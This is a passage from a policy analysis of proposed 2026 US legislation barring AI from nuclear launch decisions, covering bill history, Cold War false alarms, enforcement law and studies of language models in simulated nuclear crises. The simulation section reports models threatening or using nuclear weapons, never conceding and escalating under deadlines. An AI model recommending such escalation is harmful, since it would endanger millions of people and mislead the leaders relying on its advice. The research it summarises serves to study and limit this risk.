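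The committee sent the draft to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Its Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of Coons and Reed's bill, "Policy and guidance related to autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities acquisition". A reader looking for a nuclear provision could easily miss this section, because the sections on nuclear forces are in another part of the bill, under headings that do not mention AI.

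Liang describes the nuclear prohibition as categorical and quotes it as covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The words "or detonation" are new and extend the ban to gravity bombs, which Coons and Reed's version might not have covered.

They also bring back the fuze problem. A fuze that used AI to pick the best moment to explode could be said to decide to initiate a detonation. Because the ban covers autonomy too, a critic could even object to an ordinary fuze that fires at a preset height without any human action. The Pentagon would answer that the person who set the height had made the decision. That answer is convincing for a preset fuze, but less so for one that chooses the height itself.

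Liang points out that the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Liang also says that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought the decision ban in 2023. They did want such a ban, but only the non-binding part of their bill dealt with AI decisions.

#### Human responsibility for the use of force

Other parts of the draft could cover some of what the nuclear ban leaves out. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Kelly had written a bill on the subject with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, and Liang found that the committee used substantial portions of it. Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced another bill on military AI,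 but Liang describes only two nuclear limits from 2026, Gillibrand's and the committee's.

The draft would require the Pentagon to design and use covered systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need a way to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of failures and near misses. A nuclear strike is a use of force, so if these rules applied to nuclear weapons, they would make it difficult to replace missile crews with software, even though the nuclear ban alone would allow it.

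But they would not ban AI in execution. They might all be satisfied if an officer watched the software launch a missile and could have stopped it. The ability to intervene is also of little use once a missile is in flight. The Slotkin clause would forbid using the software to launch the missile, however closely the officer watched.

### The House bill

The House bill, H.R. 8800, would instead require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. Trump also ordered an update in his June memorandum, so this provision would mostly add congressional support for work already under way.

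An update would be a poor substitute for the Senate's ban, because the Pentagon could revise the directive again at any time. A new version might be stricter than section 1647 if it required human crews in a nuclear launch, but it could also leave nuclear weapons out, as the current version does.

The House Armed Services Committee approved the House bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, which suggests broad support from both parties. But on 30 June the House voted 224 to 198 to reject the rule for debating the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule would have let members offer 312 amendments on the floor, and would have added an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to the text sent to the Senate.

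House Republicans succeeded in passing the bill three weeks later, on 22 July, according to a statement from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212, largely along party lines, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). The close vote does not rule out a broad majority later. A year earlier, Congress began with a similar pair of rival drafts, and the House approved the final fiscal 2026 act by a wide margin.

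### The Senate floor and the wait for a final text

The Senate majority leader moved to bring up S. 4784 on 24 June. Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July, in a procedural vote of 50 to 46, because they objected to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, calling the bill "a referendum on the Iran war". Democratic senators had written the bill's nuclear ban, and the party's objections were unrelated to AI.

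The Senate does not seem to have passed its own version by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the one that had passed only the Senate committee. The question of AI was also still open that fall. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act.

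As of 5 December 2026, the ban was not law. The House Armed Services Committee's web page of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists committee drafts and House floor material but no compromise with the Senate. The page is modest evidence, since committees do not always update such pages promptly.

The delay does not mean the bill has failed. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal 1977, presidents have signed the NDAA an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began on 1 October, or in mid-November. The last two acts became law later, in the second half of December, and a similar date was still possible this time.

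#### What negotiators could do with the ban

The fiscal 2025 act is the closest precedent. That year, too, only one chamber's bill contained a provision on AI and nuclear weapons, and the negotiators rewrote it. This year's provision comes from the Senate committee and is a prohibition, so the negotiators have more to weaken.

The Trump administration should find the nuclear sentence fairly easy to accept, because the committee's ban on AI decisions goes little further than what officials had already said in public that year. The Slotkin clause would be stricter, because it would prohibit using AI to carry out a launch even under human supervision.

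The rest of section 1647 may be harder to accept. Coons and Reed's bill would require a senior Pentagon official to review many autonomous weapons and AI systems before formal development and again before the Pentagon could field them. According to Liang, the committee's version gives much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Trump, by contrast, told agencies in his June memorandum to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If the negotiators dropped the whole section to avoid the reviews, the nuclear ban would be lost too unless someone moved it elsewhere.

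Democrats have some power to prevent that. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Republicans will probably need Democratic votes for the final text, and Reed will be one of the main negotiators. It is unclear how much priority Reed will give the ban, though, because Democrats also want concessions on Iran and other matters. The negotiators could compromise by changing "may not use" to "should not use", which would replace the prohibition with a second statement of policy alongside section 1638.

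## Would AI make nuclear decisions more or less safe?

Every version of the ban is based on the idea that a computer shouldn't be able to launch nuclear weapons without a person's approval. Supporters of that idea usually point to the Cold War, when computers reported several attacks that weren't happening and people caught the errors. None of those computers used AI in the modern sense, so the cases apply to AI only by analogy.

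### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one. Because of how the system was designed, the data then spread widely through the nuclear command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. US bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off, writes Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association. But the warning center checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The warning satellites had detected none either, so officers canceled the alert, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. People had been skeptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

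On 3 June 1980 a failed computer chip caused another false warning of a missile attack, as Wright (2016) describes in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. Missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. The number of missiles on the displays kept changing, which suggested an error, and the sensors again showed no attack. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information. The response was milder, according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Officers dealt with the alarm without calling a threat assessment conference and the command plane stayed put, although some bomber crews started their engines.

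A phone call about one of the false alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, which put the warning one call away from the president. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) acknowledges that historians still disagree on some details, and sources give different dates for this call. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, places it in November 1979 and says that Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when the warning proved false. Kimball places it in June 1980 and says that the computers were reporting 2,200 missiles.

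In both years, people caught the mistake by comparing the computers' output with the sensor data. This depended more on having a second source of evidence than on intuition. A person who saw only the display would have had nothing to compare it with. A fairly simple program could have made the same comparison.

The Soviet case of 26 September 1983 depended more on judgment. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command center near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He reasoned that a US first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars showed nothing, but missiles that far away would not yet have come into their view. The false reports were later traced to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

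Petrov was right, but he relied partly on the assumption that an American attack would be large. If the United States had begun with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. He also had no authority to launch weapons. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack.

The three cases show that warning computers fail in unexpected ways and that people can stop the errors from spreading. They don't show how often people would miss an error, because if an undetected false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

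The most important fact for the ban is that people caught each error while it was still in the warning system, before any leader had made a decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise or play national leaders in invented crises. Few people want such a model to control nuclear weapons, but officials might use one to analyze a crisis or draft options, and its tendencies could then influence a president.

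In the largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank where Jensen works, ran the project with the company Scale AI. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

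No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. When the researchers added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

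The models often contradicted themselves. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Some of this inconsistency came from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves randomness in a model's answers. The Pentagon could choose a setting that makes the answers repeatable, but that would hide the problem more than solve it, since a model can repeat bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

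A model's advice can depend on the language it reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

#### Payne's nuclear games

In February 2026, a scholar at King's College London published much more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

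The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three more steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was accidental.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. King's College London's own summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, understates this result by saying that the models *threatened* nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

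| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing badly. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Nuclear moves, including mere signals, led the other side to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

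GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem much safer than it was. This is worrying because decisions about nuclear warnings nearly always have a deadline.

The rules also explain much of the nuclear use, because they rewarded whichever side escalated further, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and lost every one against the other models, but it won 75% of its games with deadlines.

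Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes the gap between their results easier to interpret. The model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's. Some of the difference arises because each game had many turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over an average game of about 16 turns. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

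#### What the scores can't measure

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested earlier models in wargames among invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The newer models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game that Payne ran but recommended them in almost none of the answers that Jensen's team collected. The three tests had different rules, so they don't show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive.

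Few studies compare AI models with human players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Neither of the 2026 studies had people play its scenarios, so it's unclear how many would have used nuclear weapons under Payne's rules.

These percentages measure only what AI models recommended in simulations, not the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. That chance also depends on how often real crises occur, whether leaders consult an AI system, and whether anyone acts on its recommendation. The simulations tested general-purpose models, without the instructions, data and tools that a military would add.

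An automatic launch system might be a set of rules connected to sensors, with no language model. The main danger would then be a false signal from those sensors. The simulations barely test for this, because the models take the facts of the crisis as given. The simulations are better evidence about AI advisers. A model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained if the deadline, wording or language changes, so one set of good results should not reassure the Pentagon much.

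### Would people catch a mistaken AI warning?

Bad advice from an AI does less harm if people reject it, but they may follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and most could change their answer.

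After receiving advice from AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the public followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups,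 they estimated that the public followed its advice 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

The cadets did better than the public, possibly because of their training. But other explanations are possible, because the cadets were volunteers and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Sorting pictures of aircraft is also very different from being a warning officer who believes that missiles are coming.

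Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This could just mean they trusted their first answer, but it shows that people don't simply obey machines. It also means keeping a human in the loop can lose some of the benefit of good software.

The cadets' sensible tendency to defer more to a well-tested adviser could be a problem in nuclear warning. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Any AI in a nuclear warning center would come with assurances of extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators might therefore be less likely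 to question a false warning from a system that had been right for twenty years.

#### A president with a few minutes

A president with a few minutes to decide could not check an AI warning directly. Participants in the experiments could at least see the aircraft, and they had practiced five times with feedback. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their error count. In those rounds, part of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. The president's position would be more like those rounds, because he or she would hear a summary of what the sensors had detected. Nobody has had practice with a real nuclear attack on the United States, either.

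The president would therefore have to rely on the warning officers. They can catch an error only if they have evidence that the AI hasn't already processed. In 1979 and 1980, they could check the computers' warnings against radar and satellite data. If one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single confidence score, and officers saw only the score, they couldn't make that comparison. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping radar and satellite data on separate displays and having someone read each one.

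A president might also doubt a warning because the political situation makes an attack seem unlikely, as people did in 1979, when relations with the Soviet Union were calm. Such doubt offers the least protection in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and a false alarm is most dangerous.

The strongest case that a ban on launch alone leaves the main risk in place is that software could wrongly report an attack and tired officers could accept the report. None of the proposed bans would apply to either step. A ban would still prevent a worse outcome, in which a machine acted on the same false alarm with no chance for anyone to object. But no US official has announced plans for such a machine, while Strategic Command does want AI to help inform decisions.

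### Could AI prevent false alarms?

Keeping AI out of the warning system would not necessarily be safer. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) strongly opposes automated launch, but argues that software able to sort intelligence quickly would be "absolutely invaluable to crisis stability". Its example is the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962 the United States photographed the ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. In the meantime, US military leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing what the pictures implied.

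AI might have been of limited help in the three false alarms. Better image analysis might have recognized the reflected sunlight in 1983 if its developers had trained it on similar reflections. It would not have helped in 1980, when a chip failed in the computers rather than the sensors, but a program that compared the computers' output with the sensor data could have caught the fault. The 1979 tape contained a realistic simulated attack, so an AI system that received only that data would probably have classified the attack as real.

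Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a system on, so they would have to use simulations. Even a very accurate system could mislead people, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examined 1,000 suspicious heat signatures a year and mistook one in 100,000 harmless ones for an attack. It would be 99.999% accurate on harmless signatures and raise about one false alarm per century. Unless real attacks happened more than once a century, any given alarm would probably be false, but an officer who knew only the accuracy figure would probably assume it was real.

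Accidents in conventional war have happened both when people rejected an automated system's output and when they deferred to it. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of machine errors and an established practice of deferring to the automated settings.

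Supporters of AI in nuclear command also hope it would give leaders more time. The closest recent evidence is from the US war with Iran. US Central Command reportedly used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets so quickly. Commanders seem to have used at least some of the time they saved to strike more targets.

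In nuclear warning, the incoming missiles' flight time sets the deadline, so confirming an attack faster would leave the president more time to think. That extra time could disappear if planners came to expect a faster decision, but AI would not force them to. This argument supports AI in warning more than AI in launching, because firing missiles faster gives the president extra time only if the decision can also come later.

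### The case for automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known American argument for going further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving US leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They were especially worried about stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. They thought a president might have six minutes at most to decide. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president gave an order, deterrence might fail.

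They considered three other solutions. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or put the enemy under the same time pressure by placing missiles near its borders. They saw serious drawbacks in all three. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces to carry it out.

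The president would approve in advance which response should follow which kind of attack. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a fair description of what would happen during an attack, but it leaves out the president's advance choice. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They conceded that AI's failures were "numerous" and that nuclear war, unlike the board game Go, gives a machine no chance to learn by repetition. They also wrote that their primary concern was not whether the United States chose this option or another.

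O'Brien replied a month later that the new weapons had changed much less than they claimed. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it would give leaders more time. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon could threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a danger for decades.

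The six-minute figure also needs care. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact, and later give a president at most six minutes to decide. If the whole flight lasted six minutes, the president would have less than six minutes to decide. They acknowledged that these missiles were still in development, and the figure doesn't apply to a missile fired from Russian territory at the central United States.

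O'Brien also objected that AI would be least reliable when it was needed most. An enemy would feed false data to US sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the exact position of every piece, a launch system would have to determine whether a silent radar meant an attack, a cyberattack or a broken cable. Designers could make it cautious enough to ignore such problems, but then it might fail to respond to the real attack it was built for.

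O'Brien wrote this in 2019, and AI has since become much better at working with messy information, which weakens his general claim that computers struggle with ambiguity. But this improvement doesn't help much with missing or forged data, because reasoning can't recover what a destroyed sensor would have shown.

The proposal's deeper weakness is that it assumes the United States must respond within minutes, when its submarines could retaliate much later. But someone must still be alive and able to give them the order. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring midair refueling for the next Air Force One, so the president could stay in the air longer. He also mentions Britain's letters of last resort, in which the prime minister leaves instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. The letters solve much the same problem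 as an automatic system, but they leave a person to judge whether an attack has really happened.

Automation might still deter better in one respect. An enemy could hope that a human leader would hesitate, or choose not to retaliate once deterrence had failed, but a machine wouldn't hesitate. According to Payne, the survey experiments in *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. The danger has the same cause as this advantage, since nobody could talk the machine out of retaliating even if it had made a mistake.

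#### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union built a similar system in the 1980s called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Lowther and McGiffin cite the journalist David Hoffman, who described it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that it still worked and that Russia had improved it.

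The Soviet Perimeter system is a weaker precedent than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. Soviet leaders meant to activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces. According to most published histories, a small crew of officers in a protected bunker would make the final decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say their system would go much further, because it would assess the incoming attack and choose the response.

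The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make a hasty launch *less* likely. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. This might have been valuable to Soviet leaders who feared a sudden strike on Moscow, but it is less so to American presidents, whose submarines already let them wait. A system that retaliated on warning, before any warheads had landed, would lose this benefit.

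As far as anyone knows, Perimeter has never launched a missile by mistake in its four decades. But if Soviet and Russian leaders have kept it switched off, as its purpose suggests, that record is not evidence that it would be safe when switched on.

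## Could the ban be enforced against the executive branch?

If the Pentagon ignored a ban on AI in nuclear launches, Congress might never find out. The systems are classified, and the Slotkin bill neither requires reports on its nuclear clause nor sets a penalty for breaking it. If the violation were discovered only when missiles were launched, it would be too late for any remedy. The ban would have to be enforced earlier, while the Pentagon was buying the software, installing it or putting it on alert.

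At that stage, the department's own lawyers, budget officers and program managers would be best placed to object, and a statute would give them grounds to refuse. But they would generally defer to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which interprets the law for the executive branch and has often taken a broad view of the president's military powers.

### Congressional oversight and inspectors general

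The armed services committees can hold hearings, demand documents and receive classified briefings. For the most secret programs, the law lets the Secretary of Defense share some details with only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee.

The committees that fund the Pentagon have more leverage. Bagenstos (2026) explains in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* that agencies have usually respected even informal understandings with these committees, because Congress could cut their money or add restrictions the next year. The Pentagon needs money every year to modernize NC3, so Congress could withhold some of it until the Pentagon answered its questions. But Bagenstos thinks this system is breaking down. The second Trump administration has refused to spend appropriated money on a massive scale, and the appropriators have mostly been passive.

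Committees also have to know what to ask about. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, requested a briefing on the AI Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik and colleagues call such interest encouraging, since even a few persistent members can keep a subject on the department's agenda. But Congress had ordered the creation of that committee by name, so Banks knew to ask about it, whereas members can't request a briefing on an AI component that Congress doesn't know exists.

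The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate a tip from inside the department. The Secretary can legally block an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans, probably including nuclear ones, although Congress must then be told. The president can also remove an inspector general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others. Bagenstos writes that the administration has repeatedly removed or sidelined officials who would check its actions from within.

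### Would a ban on spending work better?

Unlike the 2023 bill, which banned spending, Slotkin's clause bans conduct. The difference matters because of the Antideficiency Act, a law from 1870 that forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available. If Congress bars all spending for a purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so spending anything on it breaks the Act. The agency must then immediately report the violation to the president and Congress. The officials responsible face discipline, which can include removal, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

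A spending ban could therefore supply the penalty and the duty to report that Slotkin's clause lacks, but this depends on which law contains the ban. OLC accepted in *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition* (2001) that breaking a condition in an appropriations act generally violates the Antideficiency Act. In 2007 it decided that breaking a spending ban in any other law does not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, rejected that distinction in *Antideficiency Act* (2009). It cited a ban on Pentagon propaganda that Congress had renewed every year in the defense spending act and then made permanent in the fiscal 2009 NDAA. On OLC's reading, making the ban permanent ended the Pentagon's duty to report violations, a result GAO called absurd.

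The 2023 bill was a separate statute, so on OLC's reading it would have carried no Antideficiency Act penalties. A spending ban in the NDAA would have the same problem, because the NDAA authorizes spending but does not provide the money. Representative Lieu's 2023 amendment to the defense spending bill would have met OLC's test, but only for a year. Even wording meant to extend the ban beyond that year might not have worked. Bagenstos describes a housing case in which a federal appeals court held that a spending ban covered only one fiscal year, although its text applied to "this Act or any other Act" and included the word "hereafter".

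Congress could get around this by putting a permanent ban in the NDAA and adding a line to each year's spending act that denies money for anything that violates the ban. The line would go in a bill like the fiscal 2027 defense spending bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was drafting in November.

#### The Guantanamo precedent

Congress used this two-law arrangement for detainees at Guantanamo Bay. The fiscal 2014 NDAA required 30 days' notice before the Pentagon transferred a detainee abroad, and that year's spending act denied money for transfers that didn't comply. On 31 May 2014 the Pentagon sent five detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. It dated its written notice to Congress the same day.

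GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had broken both the spending act and the Antideficiency Act by using at least $988,400 of Army money. The Pentagon replied that the prisoner exchange was lawful without the notice and that the condition on its funds was unconstitutional in this case. GAO does not rule on constitutional questions. According to The Week's *GAO*, the Justice Department had approved the exchange. The same department would have had to prosecute any crime, and it prosecuted nobody.

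The arrangement did produce a public finding against the Pentagon, with an account and a dollar figure. But GAO issued it 12 weeks after the detainees had left, and a similar delay would make a finding about a nuclear launch useless.

Prosecution would be at least as unlikely in a nuclear case. In a 1984 memorandum, OLC considered an alleged violation of the Boland Amendment, which restricted US aid to rebels in Nicaragua. OLC concluded that the alleged violation could not reasonably count as a crime under the Antideficiency Act, partly because the amendment was vague and involved the president's foreign affairs powers. The Justice Department could make much the same argument about a nuclear ban that doesn't define "execution".

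A ban on spending money to *use* AI in a launch would also be hard to audit. Turning on software that the Pentagon already owns costs very little, so auditors would have almost nothing to trace. Developing the software would produce contracts, invoices and staff assignments, so the ban on development money that Deeks and Waxman suggest would be much easier to enforce.

### Who could sue?

A private citizen almost certainly couldn't enforce the ban in court. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Someone who feared an accidental nuclear war would share that fear with everyone else and could not show that a launch was imminent. An advocacy group would have the same difficulty. Even a plaintiff with standing would need evidence about classified systems, which the government could try to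 withhold as a state secret.

Lawsuits by people with closer connections to a military dispute have also failed. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a memorandum for the Congressional Research Service, lists several examples. Members of Congress lacked standing to challenge the US military campaign in Yugoslavia. A court dismissed as premature a challenge to the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq. Another court refused to hear a service member's objection to being sent to the Persian Gulf, calling it a political question that judges should not decide.

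The House of Representatives might have a better chance if it sued as an institution, especially if the ban were on spending. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (2025) cites *House v. Burwell*, a case about health insurance payments that the Obama administration made without an appropriation. The trial judge let the House sue over the unauthorized spending but dismissed its separate claim that officials had misapplied the health care law. By that logic, the House could have standing to sue over a forbidden expenditure but not over a forbidden use of software. A majority of the House would still have to vote to sue, which is unlikely when the president's party controls it.

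A contractor might also get the question into court. Suppose a company refused to supply AI for a launch system and the Pentagon ended its contract for breaching an "any lawful use" term. The company would have a concrete injury, the lost money, and could argue that the use was unlawful. The court might then have to interpret "execution". This is probably the most realistic private lawsuit, though it would require a company willing to sue its customer over a secret program.

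### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

The executive branch could also argue that the ban is unconstitutional. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces, and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation". Courts usually start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute, and that he can then prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. As of 2017, Mulligan had found no case in which a court struck down a statute for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations.

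The closest debate is over first use of nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in both chambers in January 2017 would have barred a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. Opponents of such limits argue that choosing a weapon from the existing arsenal is a battlefield decision. The legal scholar Robert Turner compared such a limit to Congress ordering a unit moved from one hill to another. In a 2001 opinion on terrorism, OLC went further and concluded that the president alone decides the method and timing of a military response. Many scholars reject that view.

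Supporters reply that Congress doesn't have to create nuclear forces, so it can set conditions on those it creates. They can also cite *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a naval seizure during the undeclared war with France. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful because it went beyond what Congress had authorized, even though the president might have had the power to order it if Congress had passed no law on such seizures.

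The president's authority over nuclear weapons may also come partly from Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the president to have weapons delivered to the military "for such use as he deems necessary" for national defense. If the Act is one source of the president's authority, a later statute could narrow that authority. *Nuclear Command and Control*, Brookings' summary of a session for congressional staff, raises the question of whether people are right to assume that the power to order a launch comes from the Constitution.

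The Senate debated these questions in 1972, when Senator William Fulbright proposed an amendment requiring Congress's approval for most first uses of nuclear weapons. Senator Jacob Javits agreed that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he doubted it could tell a president how to use one already there. The amendment lost 68 to 10. Much of the debate was about policy, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought the Constitution allowed.

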